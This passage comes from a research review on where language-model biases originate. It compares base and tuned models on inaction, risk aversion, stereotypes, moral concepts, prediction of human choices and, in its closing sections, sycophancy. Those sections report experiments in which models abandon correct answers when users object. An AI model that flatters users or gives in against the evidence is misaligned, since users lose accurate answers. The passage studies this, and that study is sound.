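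The comparison has other weaknesses. OpenAI never published exactly how its GPT-3 versions differed, so the jump from 0.24 to 0.67 may not be due to RLHF alone. The study also took the base models' answers from probabilities but the tuned models' answers from the text they wrote. It did not determine whether the biases began in pretraining.

### Two base models and two sets of instructions

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) returned to that question in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They distinguish a latent bias, a tendency the model acquires in pretraining, from an observed bias, which a test of its answers detects. Base Mistral would be an example of a model with a latent bias that showed in its answers only with the right prompt. A latent bias can't be measured directly, so they looked for signs of it in the observed biases that stay the same when the tuning changes.

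They began with OLMo 7B and T5 11B because the published tuned versions of these models had moved in opposite directions. Tuned T5's certainty score was 0.17 and its belief score for valid arguments was 0.50. Tuned OLMo scored −0.13 and −0.32, the reverse of the human biases, although its base version scored close to zero on both. So tuning doesn't always make a model more like people. OLMo's changes were also inconsistent, since its belief score for invalid arguments rose from 0.00 to 0.53.

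The researchers then tuned each base model on both instruction sets, a design they call cross-tuning. OLMo's original set was Tulu-2, a curated collection of conversations between users and an assistant, and T5's was Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. A bias that comes from the instructions should appear in either model when it is tuned on that dataset, while a bias that comes from pretraining should stay with the base model whichever dataset is used.

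They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples. General knowledge hardly varied between seeds, but some biases varied more. OLMo's three Tulu-2 runs scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias, the tested bias closest to a preference for inaction. The result of a single training run can therefore be misleading even about the direction of a bias. Study 4 by Cheung and colleagues compared single finished models, so its results could be misleading in the same way.

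The table gives scores averaged over the three seeds for five of the 32 biases. The framing effect is a change in choice when only the description changes, such as "90% survival" instead of "10% mortality". Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
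| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Certainty | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Status quo | −0.23 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Belief bias and framing scores follow the base model, since swapping the instruction dataset barely changed them. Loss aversion follows the instruction dataset, since all six Tulu-2 runs scored above zero, while five of the six Flan runs scored below zero and the other scored 0.01. Status quo scores don't follow either the base model or the instruction dataset.

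To judge all 32 biases together, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space and asked which models lay close to one another. They grouped the models by base model, then by instruction set, and calculated a silhouette score for each grouping. If $a$ is a model's average distance to the others in its group and $b$ its average distance to the other group, its silhouette is

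$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}.$$

A value near 1 means tight, separate groups, and a value near 0 means the groups overlap. Grouping by base model gave 0.104, by instruction set 0.028, and at random 0.014. Clustering the models into two groups without using either label also gave 0.104. Shared pretraining therefore predicts a model's pattern of biases better than shared tuning data does.

A second test used six models that others had built from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Grouping them by base model gave a silhouette score of 0.096, against 0.014 for grouping by instruction set. This agrees with the main result but is weak evidence for it. There are only ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, so grouping by base model would have a one in ten chance of scoring highest by luck.

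### What the clusters leave open

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases and that instruction tuning makes only minor adjustments. The first claim has some support, but the clusters can't establish the second. The silhouette score depends only on distances between tuned models. If both instruction sets raised every model's status quo score by 0.3, the distances and the silhouette score would stay the same. This method therefore can't detect an effect common to all chatbot tuning, and a general preference for inaction could be such an effect.

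Tuning can also strengthen a model's biases without changing their pattern. Suppose a base model scores 0.05, −0.02 and 0.10 on three biases and its tuned version scores 0.25, −0.10 and 0.50. Every bias is five times as strong, but their directions and relative sizes are the same. To detect this, researchers have to compare each tuned model with its own base. Where the published models allow that comparison, the changes are large. For example, T5's belief score rises from −0.03 to 0.50.

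The groups are also loose. Two models with the same base were on average about 11% closer than two with different bases, and two with the same instructions were about 4% closer. The instruction set also had a detectable effect when each bias was split into its separate scenarios. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture too, so "pretraining" here covers every difference between the two base models.

The experiment probably understates how much tuning can affect biases. To save computing time, Itzhak and colleagues trained small adapters instead of all the weights, and used 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. The published, fully trained Flan-T5 scored 0.50 for belief bias on valid arguments and 0.86 for status quo bias, while the adapter versions averaged 0.10 and 0.19. Tuning that produces weaker biases also gives the instruction data less chance to affect the pattern of biases.

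None of the cross-tuned models went through RLHF, and both base models are small and old by current standards. The results are good evidence that a base model affects which biases appear after instruction tuning, but much weaker evidence about preference tuning. They don't conflict with Study 4, which found a strong bias in the chat version of Llama 3.1 but did not detect it in the base version.

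### Stereotypes and moral concepts before and after tuning

Two studies from 2026 use more recent models and examine their internals. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured social stereotypes at more than 780 checkpoints. They compared the probability of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" with that of the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". In OLMo 2 1B, the preference for stereotypes grew fastest in the first 7% of pretraining and then levelled off. It was stronger for word pairs that occurred together more often in the pretraining text, which suggests that the model learned stereotypes the same way as other common associations.

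Post-training changed these preferences only modestly and in no consistent direction. The preference for stereotypes about professions grew by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen 2.5, but shrank by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. The preference for racial stereotypes fell slightly in all three.

Yahia and colleagues also tested whether the tuned models still used the same internal machinery. They added random noise to the word that names the group, which weakened the preference, and then restored the model's internal activity at one point at a time. The share of the effect that came back was

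$$\frac{\text{restored} - \text{noisy}}{\text{original} - \text{noisy}},$$

where each term is the preference for the stereotyped sentence under that condition. Activity copied from the base model restored the tuned model's preference about as well as the tuned model's own activity did, and copying in the other direction worked too. So tuning left the base model's representation of the stereotype largely intact.

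This is stronger evidence for a pretraining origin than the clusters provide, because it compares each tuned model with its own base. But it may not extend to advice. A stereotype is an association between words, which next-token training learns directly, and the test measures which sentence a model assigns a higher probability. A chatbot could keep those probabilities and still decline to call anyone lazy when a user asks.

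In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to moral judgement. They compared seven pairs of base and tuned models using a theory that divides morality into five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they averaged a model's internal activity over scenarios about it and subtracted the average over other scenarios. The difference is a direction in the model's activity that represents the concern. They then checked whether Reddit posts about that concern lay further along the direction than other posts did.

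All five directions separated the posts in all seven base models, though some did so only weakly. Tuning then changed the separation differently in each model family. It strengthened the separation for care in Llama 3.1 8B and for sanctity in Mistral 7B, but weakened it for all five concerns in Qwen 2.5 7B. Yu and colleagues conclude that tuning rewires moral concepts already formed in pretraining.

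A model can have a concept of care without giving caring advice, so the researchers also shifted each model's activity along the five directions and measured how much its answers to a moral questionnaire changed. Tuning made the answers about 3.5 times as responsive to these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B and 20 times as responsive in Mistral 7B, but only between a half and a quarter as responsive in the Qwen models. The concepts existed before tuning, but tuning greatly changed their influence on the answers. Part of the increase may only reflect that tuned models handle questionnaires better. Even so, the result shows how pretraining could supply the concepts behind a bias while tuning determines how much they affect what users read.

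### Risk aversion is a different kind of caution

Risk aversion is a preference for a more predictable outcome over a less predictable one, even when the less predictable one is better on average. It is easy to mistake for a preference for inaction. If a person's savings are all in one company's shares, a risk-averse adviser would tell them to sell some and spread the money, while an adviser who favours inaction would tell them to keep the shares. If the savings are in cash, both would tell them to leave the money there, so the advice wouldn't show which preference the adviser has.

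Risk aversion also differs from the certainty effect. A consistently risk-averse person might take the $3,000 prize in both lottery questions, which gives a certainty score of 0. A rise in that score after tuning is therefore not evidence of risk aversion.

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, reported that training for ethical behaviour makes models avoid risk. They tuned a version of Mistral 7B on about 180 short exchanges showing harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty, after which it described itself as risk-averse in 98% of its answers. They also had the models predict companies' investment from transcripts of earnings calls. The average forecast score fell from 0.124 to 0.001, so the tuned model predicted almost no change in spending. Tuning on all three qualities made the forecasts useless, although tuning on only one improved them.

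An expanded version, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng's *AI as Decision-Maker* (2025), covers 50 models and adds more tests. The table shows Mistral's average scores before and after tuning on all three qualities.

| Test | Scale | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate your willingness to take risks | 0 to 10 | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Bet any part of $10 | $0 to $10 | 5.65 | 1.05 |
| Choose one of six lotteries | 1 (safest) to 6 | 4.05 | 2.00 |
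| Divide money between a share index and Treasury bonds | 0 to 10, all in shares | 5.84 | 3.49 |

The $10 bet has a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a 67% chance of losing it, so each dollar bet gains about 15 cents on average. Someone who cared only about the average would bet everything. But the model starts with the money, and betting nothing is also the inactive choice, so a low bet could reflect either kind of caution. The six lotteries separate the two better, because the model has to pick one. Before tuning, its average choice was close to a lottery that pays $16 or $52. After tuning, it was one that pays $24 or $36, which is worth $4 less on average.

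Ouyang and colleagues repeated the tuning on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 8B and a small Qwen model. Across the five models, a 10% increase in the score on ethical questions was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in risk-taking. The wording of the training examples doesn't seem to explain the effect. Some of the harmlessness examples contain the word "risk", but the helpfulness and honesty examples don't, and training on those also made Mistral cautious.

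They also report that the tuned model stays cautious when told to take risks. But the share-index test suggests that the tuning may have made the model worse at following such instructions, as well as or instead of making it averse to risk. When told to be risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse, the original Mistral put 7.23, 4.32 and 3.56 out of 10 into shares, while the fully tuned version put in 3.92, 3.43 and 3.61. The tuned version's answers hardly varied with the instruction, and it was no more cautious than the original when both were told to be risk-averse. The version tuned only for harmlessness still followed the instructions in the $10 bet, staking $9.00 when told to love risk and $0.10 when told to avoid it.

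These experiments tell us a limited amount about chatbots in general, because every open model in them was already an "instruct" version. They measure the effect of extra ethical training on a tuned model, and that training was supervised imitation, not RLHF. It also lowered Mistral's score on a sentiment test from 70% to 17%, so some of the apparent caution could be pessimism about outcomes.

### Risk-taking in true base models

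Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, compared base models with their tuned versions using a 13-question scale from financial planning, on which a higher score means more willingness to take risks. One question offers a choice of $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000.

| Model | No instruction | Told to be cautious | Told to be aggressive |
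|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 27.76 | 21.36 | 31.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 25.64 | 14.69 | 42.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 26.92 | 17.92 | 38.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, tuned | 22.72 | 15.92 | 44.60 |

Without an instruction, the tuned models scored 2 to 4 points lower, but all four models were in the scale's average range. Tuning had a larger effect on how the models responded to instructions, widening the range of Llama's scores from about 10 points to 27. Ordinary post-training therefore made these models easier to steer towards risk, unlike the extra ethical tuning, which had made Mistral harder to steer.

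Wang and colleagues also predicted each model's choices between lotteries from a utility function, a formula that assigns a value to every sum of money. The best formula predicted 69.6% of base Llama's choices and 93.9% of tuned Llama's. The base model's middling score on the scale may therefore reflect erratic choices more than a moderate attitude to risk.

A low bid can also come from something other than a dislike of risk. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models what they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The average prize is infinite:

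$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{2^n} \cdot 2^n = 1 + 1 + 1 + \dots$$

People nevertheless offer only small amounts, and so did most of the models, with a median bid of $10 at the usual level of randomness. The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which cuts its average value to $21. A limit makes the game worse, so a cautious player should offer the same or less. But 26 of the 28 models now based their bids on the $21 average, about twice the earlier median. The original low bids therefore look more like guesses at a sensible number than judgements about risk. Instruction tuning often lowered the bids, but Huang and colleagues found that it left most of these response patterns unchanged.

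Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found some risk aversion in all twelve models they tested on an investment task, but the models' preferences changed with the wording of the prompt. The models also broke the rule that an extra option shouldn't affect the choice between the existing ones, as people do in the decoy effect. Fine-tuning could replace a model's default attitude to risk with one the developer chose.

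## Answers people approve of and answers people give

A normative account of choice describes what people ought to do, and a descriptive account describes what they actually do. Suppose two strangers can keep $100 if they agree how to split it, and the first offers the second $10. In economic theory, the second should accept, because $10 is better than nothing. Many people refuse because the offer feels like an insult. Someone rating a chatbot's advice might approve of accepting, or of asking for a fairer share, but probably not of turning down money out of spite.

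Preference tuning rewards the replies that raters like, so it could teach a model how people think one should behave instead of how they do behave. Shapira and colleagues call such a shift a normative bias. It could arise only if people approve of better conduct than their own, and there is some evidence that they do. De Neys and Raoelison (2025), in *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, asked people to rate imaginary reasoners who either followed their intuition or thought hard. People rated the hard thinkers higher even when both were described as equally accurate. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed the same preference, so replacing human raters with a judge model might not remove it. The ratings were of imaginary people, not chatbot replies, so they are only indirect evidence that preference tuning causes a normative bias.

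*Exploring Value Biases* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4's answers drift towards the ideal. For example, it asked GPT-4 for the average number of hours of television a person watches in a day, the ideal number, and the first number that came to mind. With randomness turned off, GPT-4 answered 3.5, 2 and 2.5. In the main run, the first number fell on the ideal side of the average for 24 of 36 topics. However, GPT-4 gave a first number between 2 and 6 for 32 of the topics, including 3.7 for the calories a person eats in a day. Such a small number will fall on the ideal side whenever the average is high and the ideal is zero, as with exam cheating.

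Their experiment with an invented hobby, "glubbing", is more convincing. They told GPT-4 how many hours 100 people spent glubbing, with a grade for each, and the first number it gave shifted towards the better-graded hours even though it reported the average accurately. They didn't test a base model, so the shift may not come from tuning.

### Good advice, unbiased answers and human-like answers

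A model can give good advice, be free of a bias, or resemble people, and each of these needs its own test. Suppose someone who paid $80 for a concert ticket wakes up with a cold. The money is gone whether they go or not. Suppose 60% of people in this position go, but only 40% go when the ticket was free.

| Standard | What a model that meets it does | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Good adviser | Asks how ill the person is and whether they could sell the ticket | See how things turn out for people who follow the advice |
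| Unbiased | Gives the same answer whether the ticket cost $80 or nothing | Change only the price and compare the answers |
| Resembles people | Says "go" 60% of the time for the $80 ticket and 40% for the free one | Compare the answers with people's recorded choices |

A model that tells everyone to go isn't biased by the price, but it gives bad advice to anyone who is seriously ill and doesn't answer the way people do.

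### Predicting people in repeated games

To test how closely base and tuned models match human behaviour, Shapira and colleagues had them predict 10,050 decisions people made in four kinds of repeated game. They scored each model by the correlation between its predicted probabilities and the actual decisions, and left out pairs of base and tuned models in which neither correlation reached 0.3. The table shows how often each type of model had the higher correlation.

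| Game | What the person decides | Decisions | Base ahead | Tuned ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Whether to accept a split of money that loses value each round | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | Whether to buy from a seller who profits from every sale, good product or bad | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | Whether to accept a price, reject it or deal with someone else | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
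| Matrix games | Whether to cooperate with a partner, or which of two options to coordinate on, over ten rounds | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |

Base models were ahead in 213 of the 235 comparisons. The comparisons aren't independent, because many of the models come from the same family and share training data, but base models were ahead in most comparisons within each of the seven largest families. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the median gap in correlation was 0.43 in negotiation, 0.36 in bargaining and 0.11 in the matrix games.

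In the main comparison, the base models read plain text and the tuned models read their chat template. Base models still won by 5.0 to 1 when both read plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both read the template. The prompt format therefore doesn't explain which type of model predicts better, though it may explain part of the original 9.7 to 1 ratio. Instructions didn't close the gap either. Base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons across ten versions of the bargaining and negotiation prompts, including one that told the models to predict what a human would do and another that told them to be selfish.

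Correlation ignores a constant shift, so a tuned model that gave "cooperate" 20 points more than its base model on every decision would get the same score. The tuned models scored lower because they were worse at telling when people would accept and when they would refuse. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people bluff and retaliate in ways that raters wouldn't endorse, and that tuning makes a model expect less of this. They didn't measure which decisions the tuned models got wrong.

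Base models might also have an advantage because they are good at continuing patterns, and the prompts included the game so far. In the matrix games, a model could do fairly well by predicting that a person will repeat their last move. Copying can't easily explain the bargaining result, because accepting an offer ends the game. Every earlier answer in a bargaining prompt was therefore a refusal, so a model that only copied would never predict an acceptance.

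### Where tuned models predict people better

The result reverses when there is no history. Shapira and colleagues tested 2,416 games that people played only once, with about 93,000 decisions, and tuned models won 57 of 71 comparisons and led in all 12 types of game. Tuned models also won 62 of 90 comparisons on 1,001 choices between two lotteries. The same reversal appeared inside the repeated games.

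| Game | Round one: base ahead | Round one: tuned ahead | Later rounds: base ahead | Later rounds: tuned ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32 | 61 | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 33 | 39 | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion | 23 | 30 | 31 | 8 |

The tuned models' round-one leads in negotiation and persuasion are small enough to be due to chance, but the change after round one is large in all three games. This pattern is good evidence that tuning doesn't simply damage a model's knowledge of people, since that should also have made its round-one predictions worse.

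Shapira and colleagues attribute the reversal to people following game theory more closely in simple, one-off decisions. In the one-shot games, people's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The correlation for the models' predictions averaged 0.41 for tuned models and 0.28 for base models.

In this test, a "normative bias" could mean a bias towards what theory prescribes or towards what people endorse, and the two can be opposites. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so the equilibrium is mutual betrayal. A model that moves towards that equilibrium is following theory, but raters who like cooperation would be unlikely to approve. The result would also fit the simpler explanation that tuned models are better at solving short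 textbook problems. On lotteries, some tuned models may predict people better because they share the certainty effect, which is a departure from theory.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, found a more general pattern in 20 datasets of surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices. Their score compares a model's predicted split of answers, $Q$, with the real split among people, $P$:

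$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{distance}(P, Q)}{\text{distance}(P, U)}\right).$$

Here $U$ is an even split between the options, so a model that always predicts an even split scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. In practice, the denominator is an average over each dataset. Across 13 pairs, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as people disagreed more (r = −0.942), and on the most divisive questions tuning made the predictions worse. On a question with two options, tuning would switch from improving predictions to worsening them at a split of about 76–24.

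Even the best models did very badly on some questions where raters might dislike the honest answer. They often scored below zero on tests of conspiracy beliefs and of Machiavellianism, a willingness to manipulate others. This fits a normative bias, although Hu and colleagues didn't isolate tuning as the cause.

The larger tuned models still beat their base versions overall on this benchmark. However, the base models' scores came from their next-token probabilities, while the tuned models stated percentages for the whole group, such as "Option A: 30%, Option B: 70%". Tuned models do much better when they state percentages this way. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports the same gap between describing a spread of answers and producing one. A researcher who asks a chatbot the same question 100 times may therefore get a worse picture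 of public opinion than one who asks once for the percentages.

### Psych-201

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compares base and tuned models on a much wider range of behaviour. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains text transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. The tasks range from gambling and economic games to deciding whether a string of letters is an English word.

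Each model's score is its average loss, calculated as in pretraining but only on what each person actually did, so a lower score means a closer match. Suppose 60 out of 100 people choose to do nothing in a dilemma. The average loss is 0.67 for a model that gives "do nothing" a probability of 60%, 0.69 for one that gives it 50%, and 0.98 for one that gives it 90%. The most confident model has the highest loss because it leaves a probability of only 10% for what the other 40 people did.

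Base models had lower loss in almost every comparison across the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. For each experiment, Binz and colleagues calculated the gap as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The average $d$ across experiments was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models tuned to accept images.

These effects are small, as even a $d$ of 0.2 is conventionally considered small. If the losses followed a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen loss from the base model was lower than one from the tuned model about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Tuning makes models slightly but consistently worse at predicting people in the average experiment. The much larger gaps in the repeated games seem specific to that kind of task.

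The gap has grown with each Qwen generation, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models became better at predicting people. Binz and colleagues tracked generations only in this family, so the trend may not hold in others. The prompts in the main tests had no chat template, which could have put tuned models at a disadvantage, but adding the template made their predictions worse.

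A tuned model could also score badly just because it is overconfident. In the dilemma above, the models at 60% and 90% both predict that a person will do nothing, so both are right about 60 people out of 100, although their losses differ. If tuning only made a model's probabilities more extreme, its accuracy would stay the same. But Binz and colleagues found that tuned models were also less accurate on the experiments with a fixed set of options. Overconfidence may still account for part of the gap, but tuning also changed which answer the models rated most likely.

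Giving a model the age, nationality, education and similar details of the person to imitate in the prompt hardly helped, changing the predictions by a $d$ of between −0.02 and 0.02.

### Tuning on what people did

Tuning can also make a model more human-like, as it did with Centaur, which learned from people's choices instead of from replies they approved of. The table gives average losses from the 2025 paper by Binz and colleagues that introduced Centaur. The specialised models are formulas that psychologists developed for particular tasks.

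| What was new to Centaur | Base Llama | Specialised model | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| The story around a familiar task | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| The number of options | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| The whole subject (logical reasoning) | 1.92 | none available | 1.65 |

For new people in familiar experiments, the typical probability that the model gave to a person's actual choice rose from about 56% to 64%. On tasks in Psych-201 that were not in its training data, Centaur improved on its base model by an average $d$ of 0.28, about twice the loss from ordinary tuning, though the standard error was 0.10. Whether tuning makes a model resemble people less therefore depends on what the model is tuned to do.

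Predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like them. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta et al., 2025) illustrates this with a game in which one option gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the two switch halfway through. Assuming that a player will repeat their last choice predicts most of their choices, but a program that played by that rule would never adapt to the switch. When Centaur played, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs not at all. The chat version of Llama 3.1 70B was worse than Centaur at predicting choices in this game, but when it played, it adapted more like a normal learner.

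Binz and colleagues had reported more encouraging results when Centaur played a related game. Its average score was within three points of people's, and it explored about as much. Namazova and colleagues found that, in the same game, Centaur didn't improve over successive choices as people do. The results for base models in the repeated games and in Psych-201 also come from predicting people's choices with their earlier choices in the prompt, so they don't show that a base model playing on its own would behave like a person.

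### More biased and less human-like at once

Vanessa Cheung and Maximilian Maier worked on both *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* and *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, although the titles seem to contradict each other. Psych-201 includes data from their research on people's moral judgements about omissions.

The two claims are compatible because they rest on different measures. A model exaggerates a human bias if it leans further than people do in the same direction, and it becomes less human-like if its answers move away from people's in any direction. In the dilemma where 60% of people do nothing, a chatbot that chooses inaction 90% of the time shares the human bias, unlike a base model with no preference. The base model still matches people's answers better, with a loss of 0.69 compared with the chatbot's 0.98.

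The same shift can also remove a human tendency from a model, or bring the model closer to people. Suppose tuning multiplies by six the odds of whichever answer raters approve of, and that they approve of caution in the first case below. The percentages are invented for illustration.

| Approved answer | People who give it | Base model | Tuned model | Effect of tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing in a moral dilemma | 60% | 60% | 90% | Exaggerates people's preference and resembles them less |
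| Cooperate with a partner who has just cheated | 20% | 20% | 60% | Loses people's tendency to retaliate and resembles them less |
| Accept a fair offer from a stranger | 95% | 75% | 95% | Resembles people more |

Chatbots in the moral-dilemma studies showed more than one of these effects. They preferred inaction more strongly than people did, but Dolan reports that they were also more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the good of a group. Researchers who tested only one of these kinds of problem would conclude either that chatbots exaggerate human failings or that they behave better than people, depending on which kind they tested.

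A single shift of this kind can't explain every result, such as the "no" bias. People didn't show this bias, so a chatbot that has it is more biased and less human-like without exaggerating a human tendency. The example also assumes that raters approve of inaction, which nobody has measured directly.

### Why less bias need not mean better decisions

*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues against assuming that a less human-like chatbot is a better adviser because it shares fewer of people's mistakes. One reason is that a bias that causes errors in one setting can be a useful adaptation in another. With the framing effect, for example, preferring "90% survival" to "10% mortality" is a logical mistake, but a doctor may choose the hopeful wording because the treatment compares well with the alternatives, and a patient who responds to that wording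 is picking up real information.

The other reason is that removing a bias isn't neutral. The comment gives the example of a self-driving car that will hit three pedestrians unless it turns and hits one. A car biased towards inaction drives straight on. Correcting the bias means deciding that the car should turn, which is a moral judgement that some people would disagree with. A company that advertises the corrected car as "unbiased" would hide that judgement, and people already tend to trust automated systems too much.

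This is a good argument against treating every departure from theory as a fault to remove. It also means a normative bias can be good or bad, depending on what the model is for. Binz and colleagues suggest using human-like models to play patients when psychiatrists train, and a simulated patient who always reasons well would be useless for that. But someone asking whether to go to a concert with a cold doesn't need a chatbot whose advice is also swayed by the $80 already spent on the ticket.

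The comment also applies its argument to biases found only in language models, including the "no" bias. The argument is less persuasive there, because a chatbot that answers "no" to both "Should it turn?" and "Should it drive straight on?" hasn't taken either side.

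## Which training stage and which recipe make the difference

Comparing a base model with the finished chatbot can't show whether a behaviour came from instruction tuning (SFT), DPO or RLVR. Ai2 publishes checkpoints after each of these stages for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, so researchers can ask each checkpoint the same questions and see where the answers change.

The studies of inaction described so far did not do this. Sycophancy, or agreeing with users or flattering them, often in ways that make answers less accurate, is the tendency best documented stage by stage.

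### Agreement before and after DPO

In August 2026, Blank, Ying and colleagues published *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU that all 49 checkpoints in the study had answered correctly, and then objected to the answers. Eleven of the objections, such as "Are you sure?", offered no alternative, and six named a wrong option. The table shows how often each checkpoint switched from the right answer to a wrong one.

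| Model and type of objection | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, no alternative named | 12.5% | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B, no alternative named | 11.4% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B, wrong option named | 97.5% | 96.7% | 94.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B, wrong option named | 71.4% | 61.2% | 65.7% |

When the user objected without naming an alternative, OLMo 3 gave in more than twice as often after DPO as before it, while Tülu 3 gave in less often. When the user named a wrong option, OLMo 3 already gave in almost every time after instruction tuning, so DPO had little room to raise the rate. The headline result therefore applies only to objections that don't suggest another answer.

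### How neutral data can teach a model to give in

OLMo 3's preference data contain almost nothing that looks like sycophancy. Only 4% of the pairs are conversations with more than one turn, and a user corrects a fact in only 11 pairs. Claude Sonnet 5, as the judge, found agreement with the user's view in 5.9% of the preferred replies and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one of the two replies accepted a false premise, that reply was preferred 10.6% of the time.

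Blank and colleagues trace the effect mainly to the pairs that set Qwen3-32B's replies above those of the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Suppose someone sees two such replies, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and has to guess which one the large model wrote. If $p_C$ is a reply's probability under the large model and $p_R$ its probability under the small one, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \ln\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right).$$

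This is the Bradley–Terry formula with $\ln(p_C/p_R)$ as the reward. DPO on these pairs therefore favours whatever is more typical of the large model than of the small one, whether or not it is better. When an objection names no alternative, Qwen3-32B gives in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6%. Giving in therefore has a reward of about 3.1 and standing firm about −0.1, even though both models usually stand firm.

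To test this, the researchers trained 15 versions of OLMo 3 using different pairs of teacher models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Swapping the labels, so that the small Qwen model's replies became the preferred ones, cut OLMo 3's rate to 0.6%. The swap also lowered accuracy on the full MMLU test to 39%, partly because a fifth of the model's answers never named an option. The model still gave in 82% of the time when the user named a wrong option.

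The most convincing check used Tülu 3, whose original preference data came from a judge model choosing among replies by many models. DPO on those data lowered Tülu 3's rate to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues rewrote the replies to the same prompts with the two Qwen models, DPO raised the rate to 27.0%. Both runs started from the same instruction-tuned checkpoint, so the difference comes from the preference training.

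The contrast between preferred and rejected replies matters as well as their content. Training OLMo 3 to imitate only the preferred replies raised its rate to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other methods that compare preferred and rejected replies raised it at least as much as DPO did.

The formula shows why DPO would reward giving in if the pairs contained such conversations, but they hardly ever do. The model must generalise from other differences between the two Qwen models, and nobody has identified which ones. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible didn't reduce the effect. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) selected pairs by another method, and removing 30,000 of them reduced the effect only slightly. If a preference for inaction spread through preference data in the same way, searching the data for cautious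 advice might not reveal the cause.

### Evidence for an earlier origin

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argue that sycophancy is mostly in place before preference tuning. They tested OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and the small open model SmolLM3 at every stage, starting with the base model, on three benchmarks:

- SycEval objects to answers about mathematics and medicine, with increasingly elaborate arguments.
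- The Perez test describes a user's background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. A model that ignored the user would score 50%.
- ELEPHANT mostly uses requests for personal advice. It checks whether the reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's assumptions.

| Test and model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
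| SycEval, OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez, OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Perez, Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT, OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

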